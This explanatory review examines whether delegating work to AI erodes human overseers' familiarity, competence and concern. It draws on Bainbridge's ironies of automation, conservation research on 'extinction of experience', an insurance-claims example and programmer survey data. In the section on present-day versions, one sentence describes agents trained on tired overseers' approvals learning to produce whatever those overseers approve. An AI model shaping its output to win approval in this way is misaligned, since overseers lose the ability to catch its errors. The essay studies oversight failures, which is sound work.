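# Delegation to AI and the loss of the experience behind human oversight

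## Delegation, oversight and the question between them

People delegate a task to AI when they have a system do it but keep some responsibility for the result. Insurers do this with claims and programmers with code. This responsibility usually takes the form of oversight, in which someone watches and checks the system's work, corrects or stops it when necessary, and decides whether the system should do that work at all. Laws and company policies on AI rely heavily on this overseer to catch the system's mistakes.

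Several writers now suspect that delegation makes people worse at oversight. The idea comes partly from conservation research, where "extinction of experience" means the progressive loss of people's direct contact with nature. Conservation researchers argue that people who lose this contact come to care less about nature and do less to protect it. Similarly, people who hand their work to AI might come to know the work less well, care less about how it goes, and supervise it worse. This extension from nature to AI is a hypothesis, and the evidence for its parts is uneven, because researchers have measured lost skill far more often than lost concern.

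### Delegation and oversight

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to AI agents goes wrong, defines delegation as giving a system the authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf. AI agents are systems that work through many steps on their own, often from a loosely worded instruction. For Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind framework *Intelligent AI Delegation*, delegation also assigns responsibility for the outcome, and they normally exclude tasks simple enough for a subroutine. Asking an agent to settle an invoice is therefore delegation, while having it add up a spreadsheet column hardly is. They also point out that a delegator can monitor continuously, at intervals, or only when some event triggers a check, so two people who have delegated the same task may see very different amounts of the work.

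*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when needed. The least demanding level of oversight it describes is taking over when the system fails. A harder one is finding errors in work that looks finished and deciding whether to override it. The hardest is relying on the system exactly where it deserves reliance, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Oversight also includes deciding not to use a system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which contains the oversight rules of the EU's AI Act, lists this among the things that overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do.

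The overseer of an AI agent can be its user rather than a specialist in a control room. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their users for approval as they work.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs familiarity, competence and concern. Familiarity is knowing from direct experience what ordinary cases, exceptions and failures in a domain look like. Competence is the ability to judge the work, find errors in it and take over if necessary. Concern is caring enough about how things go to put effort into them.

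Suppose an insurance assessor spent ten years deciding storm-damage claims by reading invoices, looking at photographs and phoning policyholders when something seemed off. Now an AI system does all of that, and she reads its summary and approves the decision. Her new job is close to a real one. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system that the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents check the cover, the weather and the signs of fraud, among other things, and work out the payout. The last agent writes a summary for a human, who makes the payment decision. Everything before the human review takes less than five minutes.

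She could lose her familiarity and keep the rest. She still knows the policy rules and cares whether people get what they are owed, but she has not opened a claim file in three years. A contractor has begun submitting near-identical invoices for houses on different streets. Anyone who read the files would have noticed by the fourth invoice. In the summaries, each invoice appears as consistent with the damage, and she notices nothing odd because she no longer knows what a normal month looks like.

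Or suppose she loses only her competence. The system refuses a claim for a collapsed ceiling, concluding that the water got in over months, not during the storm. She has seen many such ceilings, suspects the refusal is wrong, and would gladly spend the afternoon on it. But she can no longer reach her own decision from the photographs and the policy clause, so she cannot counter the system's reasoning. Nor could she process the waiting claims herself if the system failed.

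A failure of concern looks different. She sees that the refusal is wrong and knows how to correct it, but reopening the file takes forty minutes and the decision feels like the system's rather than hers, so she approves the refusal.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on philosophy and law to make a similar distinction. They consider an overseer effective if and only if that person has the power to change what the system does ("causal power"), enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), control over their own attention and actions ("self-control"), and the wish to do the job properly ("fitting intentions"). Familiarity and competence mostly contribute to epistemic access. Concern belongs under fitting intentions, and Sterz and colleagues state that an overseer who is unwilling to make the effort fails even when the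 other three conditions are met. Oversight can also fail for reasons unrelated to lost experience, such as a stop button that does not work or a shift that runs too long, so an overseer's poor performance is not enough to show that delegation caused it.

The three needs overlap. Sterz and colleagues list motivation among the things that help an overseer maintain sufficient knowledge, so an assessor who stops caring may also stop learning. The needs are still worth separating, partly because the law treats them differently. Under the duty set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that deploy high-risk systems must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with support. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, complains that the Act does not address whether overseers will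 have the skills, attention or motivation for the task. He goes too far on skills, which Article 26 covers, and Article 14 at least aims to keep overseers aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. But he is right about motivation, which neither article mentions and which would be hard to legislate for anyway. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests only that a motivating and satisfying job could make the right intentions more likely.

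### The argument as a chain

The thesis that delegation undermines oversight is best read as a series of separate claims:

- Link 1: Delegation reduces a person's contact with the work.
- Link 2: Less contact reduces familiarity, competence and concern.
- Link 3: An overseer with less of these does the overseeing worse.
- Link 4: Worse oversight permits more delegation, which leads back to link 1.

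Each link is an empirical claim that can hold or fail without the others. If each of the four had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the whole chain would have only about a 41 per cent chance. The links are probably not independent, and all of them are matters of degree, but the calculation is a reason not to accept the whole chain just because each link sounds plausible.

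Link 1 need not hold, although it looks almost true by definition. Allianz expects the automation of small claims to give its staff more time for complicated ones. If so, an assessor's contact with claims would change in kind but not necessarily shrink. In other cases the contact does disappear. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing handled 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025. An assessor who approves an AI's summaries falls between these cases. She has supervisory contact, meaning that she meets the domain only by checking or approving what an AI did there. How much such contact is worth is an open question.

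Link 2 contains three claims. A pilot may lose skill at flying by hand but still care as much as ever about landing safely. Studies of skill often measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. A fall in unaided performance is not evidence that the person cares more or less about the outcome.

Link 3 fails if checking draws on different abilities from doing, or if something other than the overseer can catch the errors. Link 4 may also fail, because poor oversight could just as well let through errors so visible that a firm takes the work back. Allianz's managers compare the system's outputs with actual claim outcomes, which might expose a drift that individual assessors had missed. The more alarming versions of the thesis depend on link 4, because it makes the loss from delegation compound when it could otherwise level off.

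### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The half of the argument about competence is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role, but still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone who can.

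Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process oscillate around the target. An operator who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become inexperienced again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so the situation demands more skill than average. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a plant develops only when operators use it and see the results, so she expected little from classroom teaching without practice. Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up with the current state of the process, and manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for it.

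She also worried about the next generation, because the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills their successors could not be expected to have. The two losses involved are deskilling, in which a person's skill declines through disuse, and unformed skill, in which a person never acquires the skill because the machine did the tasks through which people learn it. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe the present-day version of the problem, in which practitioners are responsible for AI work that they could not do themselves.

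Bainbridge thought monitoring was in one respect worse than taking over. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. An alarm can do the watching, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And because the firm installed the computer to do the job better than the operator, the operator has no clear standard for judging its decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She added that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems,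 which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge described a monitoring job without skill as very boring yet very responsible, and she wanted system designers to support operators' motivation as well as their skills. But her central argument does not depend on motivation, because even an entirely willing operator will still fail from lack of practice or the limits of human attention. The extinction-of-experience idea adds that willingness itself may depend on contact with the work. So while simulators and regular practice can restore a skill in someone who wants it, they may do little for someone who no longer sees why it matters.

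At one plant she knew, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators had lost much of their contact with the work and wanted it back. This is only one plant, and boredom or pride would explain their behavior as well as concern for the product would. Still, if the conservation analogy is right, we would expect operators who had never run a process by hand to leave it on automatic.

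### Present versions and their rivals

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026, restates the competence half for AI. It argues that overseers stay competent through practice, but AI now does the work that gave them that practice, so a better system can mean weaker oversight. Its example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out, but it does not discuss whether the lawyer still cares.

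Mitchell and colleagues go further in their August 2026 position paper. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of AI systems wears down the attention, critical judgement and skill that supervision needs. They also propose a mechanism for link 4. If developers train agents on the approvals of tired overseers, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired overseers approve. They discuss concern mainly among their solutions where, following Sterz and colleagues, they say that overseers must want to do the job well.

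Only the third version is mainly about caring. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of human enfeeblement. As AI takes over more work, people gradually lose the knowledge and know-how to maintain their own civilisation, and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". His remedy was a cultural ethos that prizes autonomy and ability. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) accepts the warning but argues that the main loss would be the capacity to care. Rousse treats this capacity as a set of skills, among them the ability to be struck by something as important and to commit to it without guarantees. These skills need practice, and a system that settles every ambiguity in advance removes the occasions for it. The argument is philosophical, and Rousse offers no measurements. It is also broader than link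 2 requires, since an assessor could stop caring about storm claims and still care a great deal about everything else.

Two rival views would break the chain. One is that overseeing work is a different skill from doing it, so a person can lose the ability to decide claims and still become good at checking decisions. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes people who work with agents shifting towards setting goals, evaluating results and intervening. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform calls the choice between deskilling and upskilling a false one, because the worker's value moves to framing the question and judging the output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) partly answers this view by separating two meanings of "judgement", knowing what one wants and being able to tell whether one has got it. Delegation does not obviously erode the first, but the second is just the sort of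 skill that fades without practice. How well people check work they no longer do is a question for experiments ("What distance from the work does to checking it").

The other rival view is that AI can take over much of the checking, so the overseer's decline matters less. This view is strongest where a machine can verify the result. Tomašev and colleagues say that mathematical proofs and formally verified code can be checked automatically, while open-ended research still needs expensive human labour or a great deal of trust. Bainbridge's question about the alarm applies here too, because somebody has to notice when the checker is wrong, though that may take far fewer people than checking everything by hand ("Ways to keep overseers practised and engaged").

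## What conservation research says about lost contact and lost care

Bainbridge's argument was mainly about competence. The idea that people also stop caring about things they no longer encounter comes from the butterfly specialist Robert Michael Pyle. He introduced the term "extinction of experience" in 1978 and developed the idea in his 1993 book *The Thunder Tree*.

Pyle was unhappy with how conservationists used the word "endangered". An insect species may number in the hundreds of millions, and so be in no danger of dying out, yet still vanish from one district after another. These local extinctions mattered to Pyle because people mostly meet the species that live within their "radius of reach", which is smaller for those who are very young, very old, disabled or poor. Pyle wrote that a species lost from this radius "might as well be gone altogether, in one important sense" (quoted in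 Shea, 2026, *"Extinction of Experience"?*).

Shea responds, "So what?" New York's pigeons are still there even if millions of New Yorkers ignore them. A common reply is that people only try to save what they care for, and only care for what they have encountered. Shea accepts this as a truth about human psychology, but it is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested its parts separately, with mixed results.

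### Soga and Gaston's model

The ecologists Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston turned Pyle's idea into a causal model in 2016. In this model, as Colléony, Cohen-Seffer and Shwartz explain in *Unpacking the causes and consequences of the extinction of experience* (2020), people experience less nature for two reasons. One is loss of opportunity, meaning fewer chances to encounter nature, as when a city builds over its ponds. The other is loss of orientation, meaning less desire to encounter nature when there is a chance, as when a child who lives beside a wood prefers to stay indoors.

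The model predicts that experiencing less nature changes people's health and wellbeing, their emotional tie to nature, their attitudes towards it, and their behaviour, including what they do to protect it. These changes feed back into the two causes. People who feel little for nature are less inclined to go out into it. They also do less to protect it, so species disappear and there is less nature for anyone to experience. Researchers have since simulated this loop on a computer ("How the decline could feed itself").

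Shifting baselines can hide the decline from the people living through it. Gaston, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Personalised ecology and the future of biodiversity*, explain that what people experience early in life shapes what they later regard as normal. Suppose a woman grew up with twenty kinds of butterfly in the local meadow, her daughter with twelve and her granddaughter with six. If one more species disappears, the granddaughter sees a small loss, from six to five, although the meadow has lost three quarters of the species her grandmother knew. People whose baseline has shifted tolerate more damage and set less ambitious conservation targets.

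In *Breaking the intergenerational cycle of extinction of experience* (May 2026), Soga and Gaston try to explain how the loss passes from parents to children. They use a framework from research on behaviour change. Under this framework, people do something only if they have the capability, opportunity and motivation. Motivation corresponds roughly to orientation in the older model. Capability is new, and includes knowing where particular species live, seeing or hearing well enough to notice them, and being able to use a field guide.

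Soga and Gaston describe two pathways. In one, parents who have had little contact with nature choose homes, gardens and friends that offer little of it, and may feel uneasy outdoors, so their children start with less of all three conditions. In the other, parents have had plenty of contact but cannot give their children the same. They might have moved to a dense city or live where neighbours consider woods unsafe for children, or the wildlife they grew up with might be gone. Children can also influence their parents, for instance when a school project changes what a family does at home.

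A new park may do little for a child who neither wants to go there nor knows what to look for. Soga and Gaston cite studies in which the desire to engage with nature mattered more than the opportunity.

Soga and Gaston present their paper as a proposal. Studies show that parents' attitudes and behaviour shape how much nature their children experience. But Soga and Gaston think genes also play a role, through traits such as eyesight and a liking for the outdoors, and they know of no study that directly demonstrates how genes and environment combine here. They also consider it unclear whether people's baseline for contact shifts, so that each generation takes its own amount of time outdoors as normal. There is stronger evidence that baselines shift for the state of nature itself.

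### Is contact declining?

Conservationists often take for granted that people's experience of nature is declining. Cazalis, Loreau and Barragan-Jason (2022) screened 1,457 papers for evidence in *A global synthesis of trends in human experience of nature* and found only 18 that measured a trend. Eleven tracked direct experience, such as visits to parks, and seven tracked how often nature appears in books, films and other cultural products.

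The eleven studies of direct experience have mixed results. Visits to US national parks fell by a quarter over 24 years, but a study of 280 protected areas around the world found rising visits in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A survey of German and Czech children spanning 120 years found that 9 kinds of experience had become less common, such as seeing a skylark, 16 had become more common, such as seeing a hedgehog, and 6 had no clear trend.

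Cazalis and colleagues pooled the direct studies and found no significant overall trend, but this does not mean that contact has held steady. For the studies with data from many years, the pooled correlation between time and experience was about −0.43, which would be a fairly consistent decline if it were real. With so few studies, though, chance could easily produce such a figure (p = 0.36).

Researchers have found a significant decline of nature in cultural products. In Disney and Pixar films made between 1937 and 2010, for example, the share of natural settings shrank and the number of animal species fell. This doesn't show how much nature people watched, since audiences may have moved to wildlife documentaries or online videos.

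The evidence is clearer that opportunities for contact with nature have shrunk. Between 2000 and 2020, the average distance from a person's home to the nearest area with little human impact grew by 7%, to 9.73 kilometres. The urban share of the world's population rose from 33.6% to 55.7% over about sixty years. Tree cover in cities fell in 125 of the 133 countries that had a meaningful amount to begin with. Much of this change is happening in countries where nobody has measured contact itself. North America, Western Europe and Japan account for 61% of the studies of trends in contact.

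People with fewer opportunities for contact with nature probably have less of it, but not necessarily, because they can travel further or make more use of the nature that is left. In 2026, Soga and Gaston still described steady declines in everyday contact, "particularly" in urbanised and high-income countries. That qualification brings their position close to that of Cazalis and colleagues, who think many kinds of experience are probably declining but consider the evidence for a global decline inadequate. Even in conservation research, then, the argument's first step, that contact is declining, is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

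### Contact and protective behaviour

People with more contact with nature also do more to protect it. *Do people who experience more nature act more to protect it?* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) pooled 12 published studies, with samples of 140 to 24,204 people. It counted only direct sensory contact with wild organisms and ecosystems, which excluded pets, livestock and anything on a screen.

People who had more contact with nature recycled more, saved more energy, bought greener products and volunteered more for conservation. The association held when Soga and Gaston adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. It was equally strong for experiences in childhood and at other times of life, which fits poorly with the common belief that childhood is decisive.

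If contact makes people care about the particular thing they have contact with, nature experience should predict actions that protect wildlife and habitats better than it predicts, say, recycling. It did in the meta-analysis, but the difference was statistically marginal. The meta-analysis therefore gives good evidence that contact and protective behaviour are correlated, but only weak evidence that the connection is specific to nature.

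This research cannot establish whether lost contact with nature causes people to care less about it, or the reverse. Soga and Gaston call for experiments and longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time.

### Which comes first?

The association between contact with nature and care for it could arise entirely because people who already love nature spend more time in it. Rosa and Collado (2019), in *Experiences in Nature and Environmental Attitudes and Behaviors*, review evidence for effects in both directions, including a study in which people who felt more connected to nature were more likely to visit parks and spent more time in their own gardens. They suggest the relation may be cyclical, with contact strengthening attitudes and attitudes leading to more contact.

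Some of the evidence that contact with nature leads people to care about it is stronger than a simple correlation. Rosa and Collado cite experiments in which time in nature increased people's sense of connection to it. They also cite a longitudinal study in which time spent outdoors in childhood was among the main predictors of environmental behaviour in young adulthood, even after the researchers controlled for the participants' environmental behaviour as children. That control removes at least part of the difference between children who already cared and those who did not.

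Other evidence is weaker than it looks. A classic study asked 45 environmental activists what had led them to their work, and childhood experiences in nature ranked first. But the study left out people who had similar experiences and did not become activists. Adults may also remember their childhoods differently because of what they now believe. A later study of 85 people working on climate change education and mitigation found no major influence of childhood nature experience.

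The measurements are also poor. Rosa and Collado knew of no validated measure of how often a person has contact with nature, so researchers mostly invent their own. Most studies measure an unrepresentative sample only once and rely on what people say they do for the environment. People who want to seem environmentally responsible can overstate both how often they walk in nature and how much they recycle, and this alone would make the two correlate.

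Different kinds of contact with nature may also have different effects. Researchers distinguish appreciative activities such as birdwatching from consumptive ones such as fishing and mechanised ones such as snowmobiling, and generally find that appreciative activities are the most closely linked with environmental attitudes. But there are exceptions. In one study, people who both hunted and watched birds did more for conservation than people who did only one of them. In another, more specialised boaters had plenty of contact with the water but were less likely to agree that manatees deserve protection regardless of the rules, perhaps because protecting manatees means slowing down, which conflicts with how they want to use the water.

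Colléony and colleagues tried to test the whole 2016 model at once. They surveyed 523 adults in and around Tel Aviv about their access to nature, their orientation towards it, their visits, their health and wellbeing, and their environmental attitudes and behaviour. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates many connections between variables together.

People's orientation toward nature predicted their experience of it better than their opportunity to encounter it did. People who felt more connected to nature visited it more and engaged with it more closely, for instance by watching animals or smelling flowers, and people with more such experience reported more conservation behaviour. Living in greener surroundings or closer to urban parks did not predict more experience of urban nature, although living near nature outside the city was associated with more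 experience of that. People who had grown up closer to green space did not feel more connected to nature as adults.

Colléony and colleagues conclude that the model is broadly valid, which is a little generous because they added paths to improve its fit to their data and measured everything at one time. The importance of orientation could just as well mean that people who care go outdoors, and they acknowledge that the data cannot establish causation. Their results still count against the simplest version of the theory, in which people's care for nature depends mainly on how much of it is nearby.

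### What the experiments show

Experiments can settle the direction of causation, because the researcher decides who gets the experience. Mackay and Schmitt (2019) conducted a meta-analysis of correlational and experimental studies on the sense of being connected to nature, which lies between contact and behaviour in Soga and Gaston's model.

In 75 correlational studies covering 27,120 people, those who felt more connected to nature behaved more pro-environmentally, with a correlation of 0.37, according to the North American Association for Environmental Education's summary *Do people who feel connected to nature do more to protect it?* In the 17 experiments, researchers tried to make some participants feel more connected and compared their behaviour with that of the rest. On average, the first group behaved more pro-environmentally by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.21), which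 would put its average participant at about the 58th percentile of the other group.

The experimental effect is equivalent to a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.37 in the correlational studies. Squaring these correlations shows that they account for 1% and about 14% of the variation in behaviour.

The gap has two obvious explanations, and probably both contribute. One is that the experiments were weak. As NAAEE points out, most of them used brief exposure to pictures or videos, and watching a few minutes of forest footage is very different from growing up around a forest. The other is that much of the correlation comes from something else, such as a general disposition to care about things, whose influence an experiment removes. The existing experiments don't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

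Mackay and Schmitt also found clear publication bias among the experiments, though not among the correlational studies. They corrected for this by including unpublished work, which made up 8 of the 17 experiments, and 0.21 is the corrected figure. A stronger feeling of connection can therefore probably change behaviour a little in the short run. These findings don't show what happens to people who have contact for years and then lose it.

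### Weight training and conservation in Brisbane

*Beyond the 'extinction of experience'* (Dean, Barnett and colleagues, 2019) is the most instructive study for applying the theory elsewhere. Dean and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 6,181 adults in Brisbane, Australia, in 2009 and surveyed the same people again in 2011 to test whether ordinary urban experiences of nature predicted support for conservation.

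People who more often used parks for physical activity with others were more supportive, as were people who exercised more often on beaches or lived near a waterway. But neither living near a park nor the amount of parkland next to the home made a difference, and people who lived near the coast were less supportive.

Dean and colleagues then tested whether an experience might lead to support through environmental concern, wellbeing or social interaction. The theory of the extinction of experience predicts the first route, and they added the other two.

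| Experience | Through environmental concern | Through wellbeing | Through social interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using parks for physical activity with others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical activity on beaches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Living near a waterway | No | Yes | No |

Only park use fit the theory even partly. As far as the analysis can tell, beach-goers supported conservation because going to the beach was associated with feeling better and seeing other people, not because it had made them more concerned about the environment.

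Finally, Dean and colleagues checked two activities that involve no nature at all, exercise classes and weight training. Both predicted support for conservation.

This result is damaging for a simple reading of the theory, because lifting weights seems unlikely to give anyone a closer bond with wetlands. Dean and colleagues suggest that a variety of life experiences affect people's capacity to support environmental causes. Someone who is healthy, content and has friends may have more attention and energy for public problems of any kind. Surveying people twice also does not rule out the possibility that the classes do nothing, and that people who organise themselves to attend them are also the sort of people who support good causes.

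Some of what looks like an effect of contact with nature is not specific to nature. One way contact leads to protective behaviour, according to Soga and Gaston, is by making people more altruistic in general. Gaston and colleagues cite an experiment in which more people helped a stranger after time in an urban park.

The same problem could arise in a study of school governors. Such a study might find that governors who often visit classrooms read the school's accounts more carefully. Meeting the pupils may have made them care more about how the school spends its money. Or they may enjoy the company on these visits, and being cheerful and sociable may make them more diligent. If the first explanation is right, governors who stopped visiting would become less careful, but if the second is right, the school could replace the visits with another enjoyable group activity, such as a choir, without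 that loss.

Any claim that losing contact with a particular kind of work reduces concern for it, including the claim about delegation to AI, depends on the first explanation. Testing such a claim would require a comparison like Dean and colleagues' exercise classes, in which some people have contact with the domain and others do something equally pleasant and sociable. If both groups end up caring equally, contact with the domain was not what mattered.

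Dean and colleagues are right not to conclude that nature is irrelevant, because environmental concern accounted for part of the effect of park use. There is probably a specific route from contact to care, but it is one of several, and not every kind of contact leads to care this way.

### Contact at second hand

Books and films can make up for lost direct contact with nature only if they also produce care for it. Soga, Gaston and colleagues (2016), in *Both Direct and Vicarious Experiences of Nature Affect Children's Willingness to Conserve*, studied this in 397 children aged 9 to 12 at one school in western Tokyo. They asked how often the children visited natural places nearby, touched plants and watched or handled wildlife. They also asked about vicarious contact through books, television programmes and conversations with parents or friends about nature.

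The children then saw photographs of 16 common local animals, from a sparrow to a slug. For each one they said whether they liked it, wanted to get close to it, were happy to have it around, and wanted to protect it. Children with more direct contact were more willing to protect the animals, and so were children with more vicarious contact. How much the children liked the animals explained most of both associations. Talking about nature was the only experience still associated with willingness to protect the animals after accounting for liking.

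The study's evidence is suggestive but limited. It covers one school beside a river, in a country with a tradition of appreciating insects. The children reported their own experiences at a single time, and their direct and vicarious contact overlapped enough that the contribution of each is uncertain. The study also measured whether children wanted to protect animals such as earthworms, not whether they acted on that wish or gave anything up for it.

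Other research suggests that vicarious contact is a weaker substitute. Cazalis and colleagues cite experiments in which pictures or simulations of nature improved people's mood and wellbeing less than real nature did, or not at all. Rosa and Collado describe a study in which people's sense of connection rose more after a direct experience than after a video. However, mood is different from concern, and there are too few comparisons to say how much concern vicarious contact can sustain. The conversations in Tokyo are a reason not to dismiss it, and talking with a parent about a beetle may matter more than watching a programme about beetles.

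### When lost contact turns into aversion

The theory so far describes people who lose contact with nature and become indifferent to it, but Gaston and colleagues raise the possibility that they come to dislike it. Biophobia, the fear of or aversion to nature, could create its own feedback loop, in which people with little contact grow wary of nature, avoid it, and so have even less contact.

Some studies link less contact with nature, and the loss of knowledge that comes with it, to more aversion. In one study that Gaston and colleagues reproduce, fewer participants were afraid of snakes after a field trip than before. In the Tokyo data, children with more experience of nature also had warmer feelings, even towards the group of animals that the class liked least (the earthworm, earwig, bee and slug). Children who are afraid of bees presumably avoid them, so this association too could run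 both ways. Aversion can have worse consequences than indifference, because people who fear wolves or bears may oppose their return to an area or kill them.

But contact can also create aversion. Rosa and Collado mention fifth-grade pupils who felt less connected to nature after an outdoor programme in bad weather than they had before it, while pupils who had better weather came back feeling more connected. Soga and Gaston restrict their 2026 account of transmission between generations to positive or neutral experiences, and set aside mosquito bites and bear attacks. This is sensible for their purposes, but it means that their theory covers only contact that people enjoy or at least do not mind.

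### From nature to other domains

Conservation research comes closest to ordinary work in its studies of farmers. According to Soga and Gaston's *Reconnecting People to Nature Across Society to Shape the Future of Biodiversity* (2026), farmers with a stronger emotional connection to nature tend to grow a wider variety of crops, use fewer chemicals and keep wild vegetation along the edges of their fields. Soundproofed and air-conditioned tractor cabs, remote sensing and automated machinery can reduce the time farmers spend looking at their own soil and plants. Soga and Gaston leave it to future research to determine whether this makes farmers manage the land with less care. Nobody seems to have tracked whether farmers' concern for their land changed as they moved from open tractors to automated ones.

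Research across the field has rarely tested directly the theory that a loss of contact with nature leads to a loss of care for it. Cazalis and colleagues observe that studies of trends have mostly measured people's interactions with nature and not how those interactions affected them. Most other studies compare people who have more contact with people who have less, or give people extra contact and look for an improvement. Neither method shows what happens when people lose contact they once had. A person who spends twenty years outdoors and then stops may keep the concern those years produced, even if twenty years indoors would never have produced it. The theory is more plausible for someone who never had the contact than for someone who had it and stopped.

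The distinction between opportunity, orientation and capability can be applied to other domains with little risk, because it sorts questions and makes no predictions by itself. For any kind of work, one can ask whether people still have opportunities to deal with it directly, whether they want to, and whether they know how. The Tel Aviv results suggest that providing opportunities may not be enough.

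It is also reasonable to expect that people who have more contact with a domain will usually care more about it. But this is partly because people who care seek contact, so the pattern is weak evidence of what happens when someone else takes the contact away. The best guess from conservation research is that this loss would have a small effect on care, but the guess is based on short experiments on feelings of connection, mostly with pictures and videos. The Brisbane results make it even less certain that the effect would be specific to the domain.

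Nature also differs from most work in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. People go to the beach because they like it, but they process invoices because it is their job. If contact leads people to care mainly when it is pleasant, much paid work may never have made people care much. On the other hand, pay, professional pride and the risk of blame can each keep workers careful even if they don't enjoy the task, while a walker who stops caring about skylarks faces no such pressure. Findings about aversion to nature are even harder to apply to work, because fears of some animals seem to be partly heritable and there is no comparable reason to expect people to fear an unfamiliar spreadsheet.

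Shifting baselines may transfer best to the workplace, because they require only that people judge the present against what they first knew, which isn't specific to nature. Soga and Gaston report that such shifts are widespread among farmers and fishers, who work with nature for a living and have a financial interest in noticing its decline, so neither expertise nor self-interest seems to protect people fully. One advantage of a workplace over a fishing ground is that it often keeps records of how things used to be. A new employee can compare this year's errors with those of ten years ago, if somebody counted them at the time and the employee thinks to look.

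## What contact with the work is left after delegation

Delegation can leave a person with nearly as much contact with the work as before, or with none. Once an insurance firm brings in AI, an assessor who used to decide storm-damage claims might still decide them with its help, approve or spot-check its decisions, read reports about them, or move to another department. Each option leaves her with less contact with the claims than the one before it.

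| Contact | Ordinary cases | Exceptions | Failures | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Every file | All of them, and she has to settle each one | Her own mistakes, when a policyholder appeals | She phones them |
| Doing it with AI help | The files, with the AI's reading alongside | Most of them | Her own mistakes and the AI's | She phones some of them |
| Supervisory contact: approving | A summary of every file | Those that show up in a summary | The AI's mistakes, if she notices them | Names in a summary |
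| Supervisory contact: sampling | A few files in full | Those that fall in the sample | The AI's mistakes in the sample | Seldom |
| Vicarious contact | Monthly totals | The striking ones, retold | Those that somebody else found | Complaint figures, or a story |
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

An assessor who approves every decision from a summary hears about every claim but examines none of the files, while one who samples examines a few of them properly. Suppose 400 claims come in each month and one in a hundred contains a suspicious invoice. An assessor who handled every claim would see about four such invoices a month. One who sampled 5% would open 20 files a month and see a suspicious invoice about once every five months, which is probably too seldom to learn what they look like.

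The steps are only roughly in order. A manager who opens no files but takes calls from angry policyholders may know more about the people affected than an assessor who looks at photographs all day. Supervision also adds a new kind of contact, with the AI's own mistakes. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of how programmers' habits changed over two years, one programmer describes triple-checking AI-written code and still feeling uneasy about it.

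*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that generative AI has extended delegation beyond doing the task to evaluating work and framing the problem. If a second AI system checks the claims and the assessor reads its weekly report, her contact with the work has become vicarious, even if her job title is still supervisory.

### What programmers do less of

Much of the evidence on how delegation changes people's contact with the work comes from programmers. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed 48 people who program with AI (33 software engineers, 9 students and 6 researchers or educators). They rated 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

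The two ratings differed significantly for 12 statements. Ten described things that respondents do or experience less with AI. The other two, losing track of what code is supposed to do and switching between tasks, were more common with AI. These are some of the average ratings:

| Statement (shortened) | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 2.46 | 4.19 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 2.69 | 3.92 |
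| I enter a state of deep focus | 3.02 | 4.25 |
| I have control over the code's design | 3.38 | 4.54 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| I review other developers' code | 3.25 | 3.92 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 3.73 | 2.85 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.04 | 4.15 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.52 | 3.44 |

The differences in the last two rows are not significant. A further test indicated that the two ratings for fixing bugs were practically the same. Programmers apparently still fix bugs about as much as before, but they do less of the reading, stepping through and talking that used to help them get to know the code.

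The result for writing code is harder to interpret. Twenty respondents said they write more original code with AI, 16 said less and 12 said the same. The survey did not define "programming with AI", so some respondents may have counted code that an AI wrote at their request.

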